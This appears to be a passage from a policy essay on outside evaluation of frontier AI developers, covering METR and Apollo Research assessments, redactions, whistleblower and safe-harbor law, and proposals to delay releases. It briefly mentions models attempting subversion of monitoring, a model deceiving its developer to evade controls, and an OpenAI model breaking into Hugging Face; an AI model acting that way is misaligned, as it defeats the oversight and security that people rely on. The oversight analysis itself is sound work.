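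METR also admitted that it had held back somewhat. Because it relies on strong working relationships with the companies, it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak, marginal claims is normal editing. But customers and regulators would want comparisons between companies, and METR avoided them even though no company had the power to forbid them.

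A reader commented on METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true of most voluntary testing, but METR can walk away more easily than most testers. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and, according to its *Updates* list, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A small firm that depends on testing fees has much more to lose by offending a client.

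### The November 2026 assessment at Anthropic

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. If models help build better models, which then help even more, progress could become too fast for safety work to keep up.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made its estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

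METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It stressed that this estimate was uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

These conclusions appeared in full, but METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secrets.

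The evidence that remained is much less conclusive. It centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Analysis of the index | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
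| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A careful reader could conclude from these numbers that the right figure is 1.4. To accept "about twice" with much confidence, the reader would have to trust METR that the hidden evidence supports it.

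Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.) Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might slow the acceleration. Anyone who wants to know whether the acceleration will continue would look at that analysis first.

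METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. This makes the secrecy more harmful, because it helps to have several people interpret ambiguous evidence independently, though one honest witness may be enough when the evidence is clear.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is still respectable. A detailed account of how one company doubled its rate of progress could help its competitors do the same, which people who worry about the speed of AI development would not want. But redactions that protect the public from a faster race can also protect the company from criticism, and an outsider cannot tell how much they do of each.

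### What METR could tell readers about the private version

On the same day, METR published a companion review that makes a better case for free publication than the main assessment does. It covers Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which METR had also read in a private version.

In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the text that METR read in private was less definite. Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

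The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters more than it normally would because Anthropic has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

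In this case, publication did much of what its defenders want. METR compared the public document with the private one, found the public one too confident and said so publicly. Anthropic could not prevent this, although it could have redacted the figures. Only someone with access to both versions and permission to write about them could have published the comparison. But the review did not come out until 5 November, and the models dated from July.

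### The terms for embedded assessors

METR began its study before Anthropic announced, on 15 October, that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In the study, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. The announced terms seem to limit redaction somewhat more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information. This may make little difference in practice, since Anthropic decides what falls into those categories, and training data and compute figures presumably would.

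OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo has given the most detail about its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. It is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. One will cover whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. The other will cover evaluations, the use of models inside the company, and whether OpenAI would detect such behaviour. The table's OpenAI column describes Apollo's terms unless otherwise noted.

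| | Anthropic, October 2026 (METR) | OpenAI, November 2026 (Apollo Research) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company equipment, desks and internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour; no internal Slack for any assessor |
| Contact with staff | About fifteen interviews in the study that ended in October | Employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance; Apollo must involve OpenAI if others approach it |
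| Grounds for redaction | Predefined categories of sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Delay before publication | METR published its study a week after the work at Anthropic ended | OpenAI's September principles give a developer time to fix problems first |
| Dispute resolution | Anthropic decides whether material falls into a category | OpenAI lists dispute resolution among the pilot's protocols; Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions |

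The access at Anthropic looks considerably broader, but Apollo's terms have one clear advantage on redaction, which is that they explicitly rule out redacting for a bad motive. A company can nearly always find another reason to remove an embarrassing passage, but if OpenAI removed only the evidence for Apollo's harshest findings, Apollo could at least point to the rule.

The entries on delay describe a single case at Anthropic and a general principle at OpenAI. It is reasonable for an assessor to give a company time to fix a security hole before describing it in public, and security researchers commonly do this. Waiting for a fix makes less sense when the assessor's objection is that the company should not release the model in its present state, because the company could launch the model before fixing the problem.

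Companies also grant most of these terms voluntarily and can withdraw them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also argues that METR is too close to the company, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

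The point about authority is hard to answer, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The charge of closeness is harder to judge. METR has twice published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which suggests that METR's staff are willing to criticise the company, but we don't know what they decided to leave out. Closeness is also a question at OpenAI, which considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire declined.

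### When an employee tells an assessor something

Apollo has also agreed not to publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer mentions to an Apollo assessor that the team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was raising too many false alarms. One claim Apollo is assessing is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and the monitor would have recorded no attempts while it was off. If Apollo found the gap in the monitoring records, it could publish that finding without mentioning the engineer, subject to the usual redactions. If the records were unclear, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer had said. If OpenAI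 declined, Apollo could report that it had asked for an attestation, had not received one, and was therefore less sure about the claim, but it could not report that someone had switched off the monitor.

A rule like this is reasonable because the engineer might have misremembered the weekend or misunderstood why the monitor was off. An official confirmation is also worth more to readers than an anonymous remark, because the company has to answer for it if it is false.

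By asking for an attestation, Apollo puts the engineer at risk, because the request shows OpenAI that somebody has talked about the monitor. If only a few approved employees know about the monitor, OpenAI can easily guess who talked. Employees can work this out and may say less. An assessor can reduce the risk by looking for documents first and asking about several topics at once, but this would use up some of Apollo's four months.

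### Sam Altman's promise

Some criticism of OpenAI's programme is about what the company promised. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged that it would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The pledge followed a similar commitment by Anthropic and the news that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face.

The critics think the November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that conversations with employees matter because they reveal an assessor's blind spots. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable. He welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily, but he thinks the company appears to be retreating from Altman's pledge.

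OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it hopes to help establish best practices. The company also has a process for giving assessors official statements about what they have learned informally. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge when it made this argument.

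Ahmad's defence is fair for an assessor with a narrow question. A team that wants to know whether a monitor works, for example, may not need to read anyone's messages. The defence is weaker for an assessor who might object to a release, since the reasons for an objection often lie outside the original question. An assessor with access to Slack might see a researcher complain that the team had skipped a test to meet a deadline.

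### Minimum conditions set by the evaluators

If companies set the terms separately in each agreement, evaluators who insist on good terms risk losing work to those who don't. Shared minimum conditions could prevent this. According to its *Careers* page, METR has contributed to two evaluation standards, STREAM and the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1.

Evaluators have also made demands. Apollo Research argues that meaningful testing requires the same level of access as an employee has. Some severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. After the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR asked for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating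 a test may require access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If nobody else can repeat a test, readers have to trust the tester for both the result and its interpretation.

Who should pay outside testers is also unsettled. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could fund such evaluators and secure their access and independence.

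A minimum condition works only if evaluators turn down work that fails to meet it. But Apollo published its demand for employee-equivalent access on 29 September and accepted much less from OpenAI seven weeks later, and METR still worked under an approval clause in June. Both may well have been right to accept, since the public usually learns more from a limited assessment than from none. But companies that have seen evaluators accept weaker terms have little reason to offer stronger ones.

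### Publication that comes too late

The most independent of these publications came late. METR published its review of Anthropic's February report on 8 May, and its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November, long after Anthropic had made the decisions that the reports were meant to justify. METR did test GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but it had less editorial freedom because OpenAI had to approve what METR published about it.

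Testers could narrow this gap by publishing a short verdict at launch and their full reasoning later. A statement such as "We do not think the evidence supports this release" reveals no trade secrets, and METR can already share its highest-level conclusions freely under its terms with Anthropic. The tester would need to finish before launch, and the agreement would have to let it publish the verdict immediately, even if the two sides were still arguing about redactions. The verdict would only inform the public, and the company could still release the model.

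Readers of a quick verdict would also have to take even more on trust, at least until the evidence followed. If the company never releases the evidence, someone with legal powers may have to ask for it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see METR's full report on Anthropic, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company.

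## The view that the law should protect testers who speak out

Congress can only subpoena evidence it has some reason to ask for, and most of the outsiders who could tell it what to look for have signed NDAs. Supporters of legal protection think company promises cannot solve this. OpenAI, for example, has a policy against retaliation, but a complaint would embarrass OpenAI, and it can rewrite the policy.

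Most of the evidence comes from employees. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Almost nobody could prove retaliation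 in such a case, and Sayidali and colleagues think this difficulty alone discourages others from speaking.

Outside testers usually have no equity to lose, but a developer can drop them more quietly than it can fire an employee. It can decline to renew a consultant's contract or close a researcher's account without giving a reason. It can also sue for breach of the NDA, and a freelancer might not be able to afford a defence even against a weak claim.

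Whistleblower protection and safe harbor address different parts of this problem. Whistleblower protection forbids retaliation against people who report a danger or a breach of the law, usually to an authority or to someone responsible inside the company, and it often overrides an NDA for that report. Safe harbor is a promise, by contract or law, not to sue people who test and report in good faith or cut off their access. Whistleblower protection matters more to hired red-teamers, who already have permission to test, while safe harbor matters more to researchers who test a public model without asking anyone.

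### California protects employees

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main protection is for a "covered employee", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as an employee responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

Read alone, the definition could include a METR researcher, who is an employee and assesses this kind of risk, but the rest of the chapter suggests that it doesn't. The chapter requires the developer to notify covered employees of their rights, for instance through notices in its own workplaces. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that contractors fall outside the law and that evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation. It acknowledges that a contractor who works full-time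 for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. A red-teamer hired for two weeks would find that much harder.

California's legislators had considered a wider rule. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have extended its protections and internal reporting channel to developers' contractors and subcontractors, according to the National Law Review. Early drafts of SB 53 also covered contractors, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

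A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack that a human directs does not count, however large.

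The employee may report the problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct it. The developer may not use a contract to prevent this. The law does not protect a report to the press.

Employees can also report a company for breaking its own safety framework, which is probably the more useful option. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and forbids materially false statements about their compliance. A company that breaks its framework therefore breaks state law, and California's general whistleblower statute lets any employee report that. An employee who knows that the company skipped a test promised in its framework does not have to show that the model is dangerous, but an outside tester who knows the same thing has no equivalent protection. The developer must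 also summarise how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but the law does not explicitly require it to publish their advice about the release.

Any member of the public, including an outside tester, can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. However, most of the incidents the law lists involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, which is where an outside tester is most likely to see it.

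Employees have fairly strong remedies. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. But the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. LawAI also notes that New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and protects reports of significant danger to even one person.

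### The federal bill covers contractors

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". They may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or someone in the company with authority to act.

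No contract can waive these rights, so an NDA could not defeat a claim for retaliation over a protected report. A person who won such a claim would get reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for their losses, including legal costs.

The bill counts only those who pay the whistleblower for work as employers, which is a problem for many outside testers. When a developer hires an evaluation organisation, the organisation pays the staff. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, conclude that these staff would have no protection against the developer whose conduct they report. The bill would probably stop their own employer from firing them, but not the developer from ending the partnership. An individual expert who tests without pay, perhaps to stay independent, would also lack protection against the developer.

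Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who gets access to a non-public AI system or related safety information under a written agreement with a developer. Their version would protect organisations as well as individuals. It would cover retaliation by any entity that can influence the tester's work under a written contract, whether or not that entity pays the tester.

Supporters of this view have a good precedent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected people who reported fraud at public companies. The Department of Labor read the act narrowly. The lawmakers who wrote it complained that the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also protected employees of a public company's contractors. Outside evaluators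 could spend years on similar litigation if Congress does not change the present wording.

The bill has not become law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower provisions. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies still listed whistleblower protection among the measures that deserved Congress's attention. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee.

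### The European rules follow the work

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report certain breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work. It explicitly covers the self-employed and people who work under the supervision of a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects organisations that a whistleblower works for, and it counts the cancellation of a contract as retaliation. These terms suit an evaluation organisation much better, since it may lose its access because one of its researchers has made a report.

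The AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Protection against retaliation for these reports began on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025, so people who used it in the first eight months risked retaliation without this protection.

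The European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models or certain AI systems. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists contractors among them. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page says they can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An evaluation organisation that wants to report in its own name could use a separate complaint tool. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes that tool as open to legal persons as well as individuals. It does not allow anonymous complaints.

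Under the directive, an NDA does not stop someone from making a report if they reasonably believe they must disclose the information to reveal a breach. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

The tester's report must still concern a breach of the law. The AI Act makes this condition easier to meet because it requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a release that leaves a serious risk unaddressed may be unlawful. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

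The table shows how the three sets of rules would probably apply to different testers. Courts have not settled most of these questions.

| Tester | California's SB 53 | Federal bill, if enacted | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer paid by the developer | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | Yes | Yes |
| Worker employed by a vendor | Probably not | Against the vendor, but probably not the developer | Yes |
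| Staff of an evaluation organisation | No, on LawAI's reading | Against their own employer, but not the developer | Probably, since they learned of the breach through work |
| The evaluation organisation itself | No | No | Yes, if the retaliation is for a report by its staff |

### A red-teamer with a week left

Suppose a developer hires a microbiologist as a freelance red-teamer under an NDA. A week before launch, she finds that the model will correct mistakes in a procedure for growing a dangerous virus, even with its safeguards on. The company reads her report, considers the risk acceptable and keeps the launch date. She thinks the release could lead to deaths, but she knows of no law it would break.

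California's SB 53 may well cover the danger, since its list includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, but the law does not protect her. If she wrote to the attorney general anyway, the company could end her contract and sue, and she would have to argue that a court should not enforce an NDA against a report to the state. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a secret to an official, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law.

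A tester's best option in California is probably to persuade someone inside the company. A member of the developer's safety team is very likely a covered employee, and may take her findings to the attorney general if he has reasonable cause to believe the danger is real. The tester herself would have told nobody outside the company. But the employee would be risking his job over a stranger's test results, and he has presumably already heard his colleagues explain why the risk is acceptable.

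If the federal bill were law, she would be much better off. She would count as a covered contractor because the developer pays her directly, and she could take her concern to a member of Congress despite the NDA. The phrase about failing to respond appropriately would be her main difficulty. Gitau and colleagues warn that a company could point to almost any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the whistleblower had no protection. In her case, the company might say it had read her report and added a filter. If it dropped her, she could complain to the Department of Labor, but she might have to wait 180 days before she could go to court. Even double back pay would not be much money on a short contract.

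In Germany, she would first want a lawyer to check whether the release is really lawful. The AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks may apply, and a reasonable suspicion that the company is about to breach it could be enough. The German whistleblower act of 2023, which implements the directive, protects freelancers but covers only certain areas of law, so the lawyer would also need to check that it covers her case. If the lawyer was satisfied on both points, she could use the AI Office's tool or Germany's external reporting office, and the NDA would not stop her. But if she accepted that the company had met all its duties and simply thought the law too weak, the act would not protect her.

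A tester is short of time in every jurisdiction. Under the directive, an authority may take three months to tell a whistleblower what it has done. She could go public on the ground that the danger is imminent, but a court would decide afterwards whether she was right.

### Safe harbor for independent testing

The idea of a safe harbor comes from computer security, where companies often promise not to sue researchers who look for weaknesses and report them responsibly. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed something similar for AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked developers for a legal commitment not to sue good-faith researchers and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts. The technical commitment matters because red-teaming looks a lot like misuse. A company's automatic systems may close the account of anyone who asks about nerve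 agents, including a chemist testing the safeguards.

Longpre and 33 others developed the idea in 2025 in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises the proposals. The first is a standard flaw report that identifies the system, records when the problem occurred, gives steps to reproduce it, and names the policy it breaks. For harmful outputs, they also want the report to include how often the problem appears. A single screenshot does not show whether a safeguard fails once in ten thousand attempts or every other time, and the two cases need different responses.

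The paper also offers legal wording that companies can adopt. Terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, if read broadly, can make ordinary testing a breach of contract. Under the proposed safe harbor, the company publishes rules for researchers and promises not to take legal action unless there is evidence that someone broke them. It also sets up a channel for anonymous reports and pays bounties for flaws. Longpre and Appel note that existing bounty programmes often cover only security problems, such as a way into a company's servers, so someone who finds a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice may not earn a reward.

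Finally, a central Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every company affected. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, but researchers may report it to only one developer, if they report it at all. The center could also coordinate timing, so that one company does not publish the details before the others have fixed the problem.

Developers have adopted parts of this. According to the 2024 paper, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing safe harbor to some academic safety research, although the scope remained unclear. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, goes further. Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators who follow certain rules when they test and publish, and normally may not delay publication for more than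 30 business days. Meta declined to sign. These promises apply to models already on the market, so they do not protect testers who object before a release.

Safe harbor does little for a tester who has signed an NDA. The 2025 proposals are mainly for what Longpre and Appel call third-party researchers, who have no contract with the developer. A hired red-teamer already has permission to test a model in ways that would get an ordinary user banned, but is not allowed to talk about the results. A company can promise never to sue over testing and still keep every right to sue over disclosure.

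A safe harbor could help indirectly. OpenAI already lets testers publish what they find independently on a released model, but if the idea for a test came from confidential work, a company might argue that the results also drew on confidential information. A sensible safe harbor would explicitly let former testers repeat their tests on the public model. A coordination centre could make a similar exception so that testers under an NDA could at least warn other developers about a shared flaw, but each company would have to write this exception into its contracts.

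### What could go wrong

Developers worry most about leaks of dangerous information, and the microbiologist's report would have to contain some of that information to be credible. SB 53 deals with this risk reasonably well. It exempts whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report on. The federal bill allows reports to any member of Congress but sets no comparable rules for handling them.

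Gitau and colleagues want federal law to protect some public disclosures too, for instance when official channels have failed. They would exclude classified information, but if a private company's model wrote a procedure for growing a virus, that exclusion would not normally cover it. A safer version might let testers publish their conclusion and the kind of danger involved, but not the method.

People may also report in bad faith or out of self-interest. Some testers work for several competing developers, and a consultant who expects to lose a contract might file a report for leverage. The laws deal with this by requiring a reasonable belief, which someone reporting maliciously would often lack. But Gitau and colleagues also propose presuming retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, which would make the problem worse for short contracts. The presumption makes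 sense for an employee who suddenly loses a permanent job, but a two-week testing contract nearly always ends within 90 days of anything the tester reports. The law would therefore need to distinguish a contract that ran out from one the company cut short.

Risks that break no law are harder to address. A company can reasonably ask how to comply with a standard as vague as "substantial and specific danger". Sayidali and colleagues reply that this wording has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. They give the example of the OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned the government.

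Their answer seems right about protection. The law would require only that the employee's belief be reasonable, not that it be correct. METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much reasonable assessments of one model can vary. A reasonable-belief rule can protect testers on both sides of such a disagreement.

Developers might also respond by inviting fewer outside testers. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it does not require an outside test of every model. A company that feared reports to the attorney general could choose more compliant testers or give them less access. This is a drawback of protecting testers, but also a reason to give the same protection to every tester with access to an unreleased model, because developers then could not avoid the law by choosing one kind of contractor over another.

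Protecting testers also doesn't make the authorities act. LawAI writes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. An official could therefore agree with a lawful, well-founded warning about next week's release and still have no power to postpone it.

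## The view that an objection should be able to delay a release

Legal protection helps a tester who objects, but it doesn't change the launch date. Some campaigners, researchers and legislators therefore want to require a company that receives an outside warning to answer it, pass it to someone senior to the people planning the launch, or delay the release.

The argument starts from the conflict of interest developers have in approving their own models. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares AI developers to drug companies, which do not get to approve their own drugs. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers also largely decide what gets assessed, who assesses it, who pays and what the public hears. In its September letter to the Senate, ARI wrote that voluntary commitments go only as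 far as the companies allow, and asked for mandatory independent audits and binding government standards. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told reporters that government must be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk to national security (CGTN, 2026).

These are good reasons for giving someone outside the company power over a release, but that person need not be the tester. Under most of the proposals, a regulator would hold the power and testers would supply evidence. A regulator can overlook an objection too, so testers would still need some right to have their objections considered.

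### From a written answer to a hold

A right to delay a release needs a definition of which objections count, or a single tester could use it over something as minor as a model's tone. The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets much the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's law. An objection could qualify if the tester argued in writing that the release would leave a risk of that size without adequate safeguards. A breach of the company's own danger threshold could also count, and would usually be easier to establish.

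| Step | What the tester would have to do | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | State the objection, the version tested and the evidence | Reply with reasons before launch and name who decided |
| Referral to the board | Explain why the risk meets the definition, and answer directors' questions | Give directors the full objection, not a summary, before launch |
| Referral to a regulator | The same, in a form that officials can store securely | Send the regulator the objection, its reply and the evidence for both |
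| Hold | Say which fix or test result would settle the matter | Postpone the release until someone resolves the dispute or a time limit expires |

Even a written answer would help the microbiologist who found that a model would correct a procedure for growing a dangerous virus. With perhaps a day's work, the company might show her that the model corrects only mistakes that anyone could correct with a textbook, and she might then withdraw the objection. But the company could also send her an evasive answer and release the model on schedule.

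A referral to the board would put the tester's letter in front of directors who can overrule the launch team. Few directors know much about viruses, so they would probably ask management, which has already rejected her view. The board would therefore need the power to commission a second opinion. A referral to a regulator avoids this problem, but it achieves little if the regulator has no clear power to act on a lawful release, as is the case with California's attorney general.

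A hold on a release needs a rule about who can end it. If only the tester who objected can end it, that tester has a veto. If the company can end it by declaring the fault fixed, the company judges its own repair, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A workable hold would therefore need a third party, such as a second tester, a regulator or a court, to decide whether to end it, and a date on which it lapses if nobody has decided.

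### What reviewers can do in other industries

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, found little public evidence that AI companies consistently act on testers' findings. It compared evaluation organisations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for response, remediation, verification and follow-up, inspired by those industries, could make AI companies respond more consistently. American law has examples of every step in the table above.

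The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order changes. But when it sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. This duty applies to a government department, though there is no obvious reason a company could not have a similar one.

Finance has the best precedent for a referral. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act at a public company and management does not deal with it, securities law can require the auditor to report to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the auditor does not receive a copy of that notice in time, it must send its report to the commission, whether or not it resigns. The law also protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they say in such a report. An AI tester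 with the same duty would not have to choose between loyalty to the client and a breach of contract, because the law would require it to report. However, the duty covers only illegal acts, and many dangerous releases would be legal.

Drug companies cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the agency can also stop a clinical trial. The FDA's outside advisers have much less power. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of the advisers who voted had accepted the main trial as primary evidence that it worked. The ethics boards that review trials have more power than these advisers, because they can suspend a trial after unexpected serious harm to participants. Some of these boards are private firms that the trial's sponsor pays. They are the closest parallel to a private AI tester with the power to hold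 a release.

Federal inspectors work on site at American meat plants, which cannot sell meat without an inspector's mark. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps inspectors at nuclear power plants and can order a reactor to shut down. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites on-site checks in food and energy as precedents for putting assessors inside AI companies. But an embedded assessor from METR or Apollo Research does not have a federal inspector's legal powers.

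In most of these cases, the person who can stop the product is a government official. Private reviewers more often have a right to an answer or a duty to escalate. Those powers seem a more realistic model for a freelance red-teamer than a veto.

### What the White House Accord gives an auditor

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the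 board receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company fixes any problems they identify.

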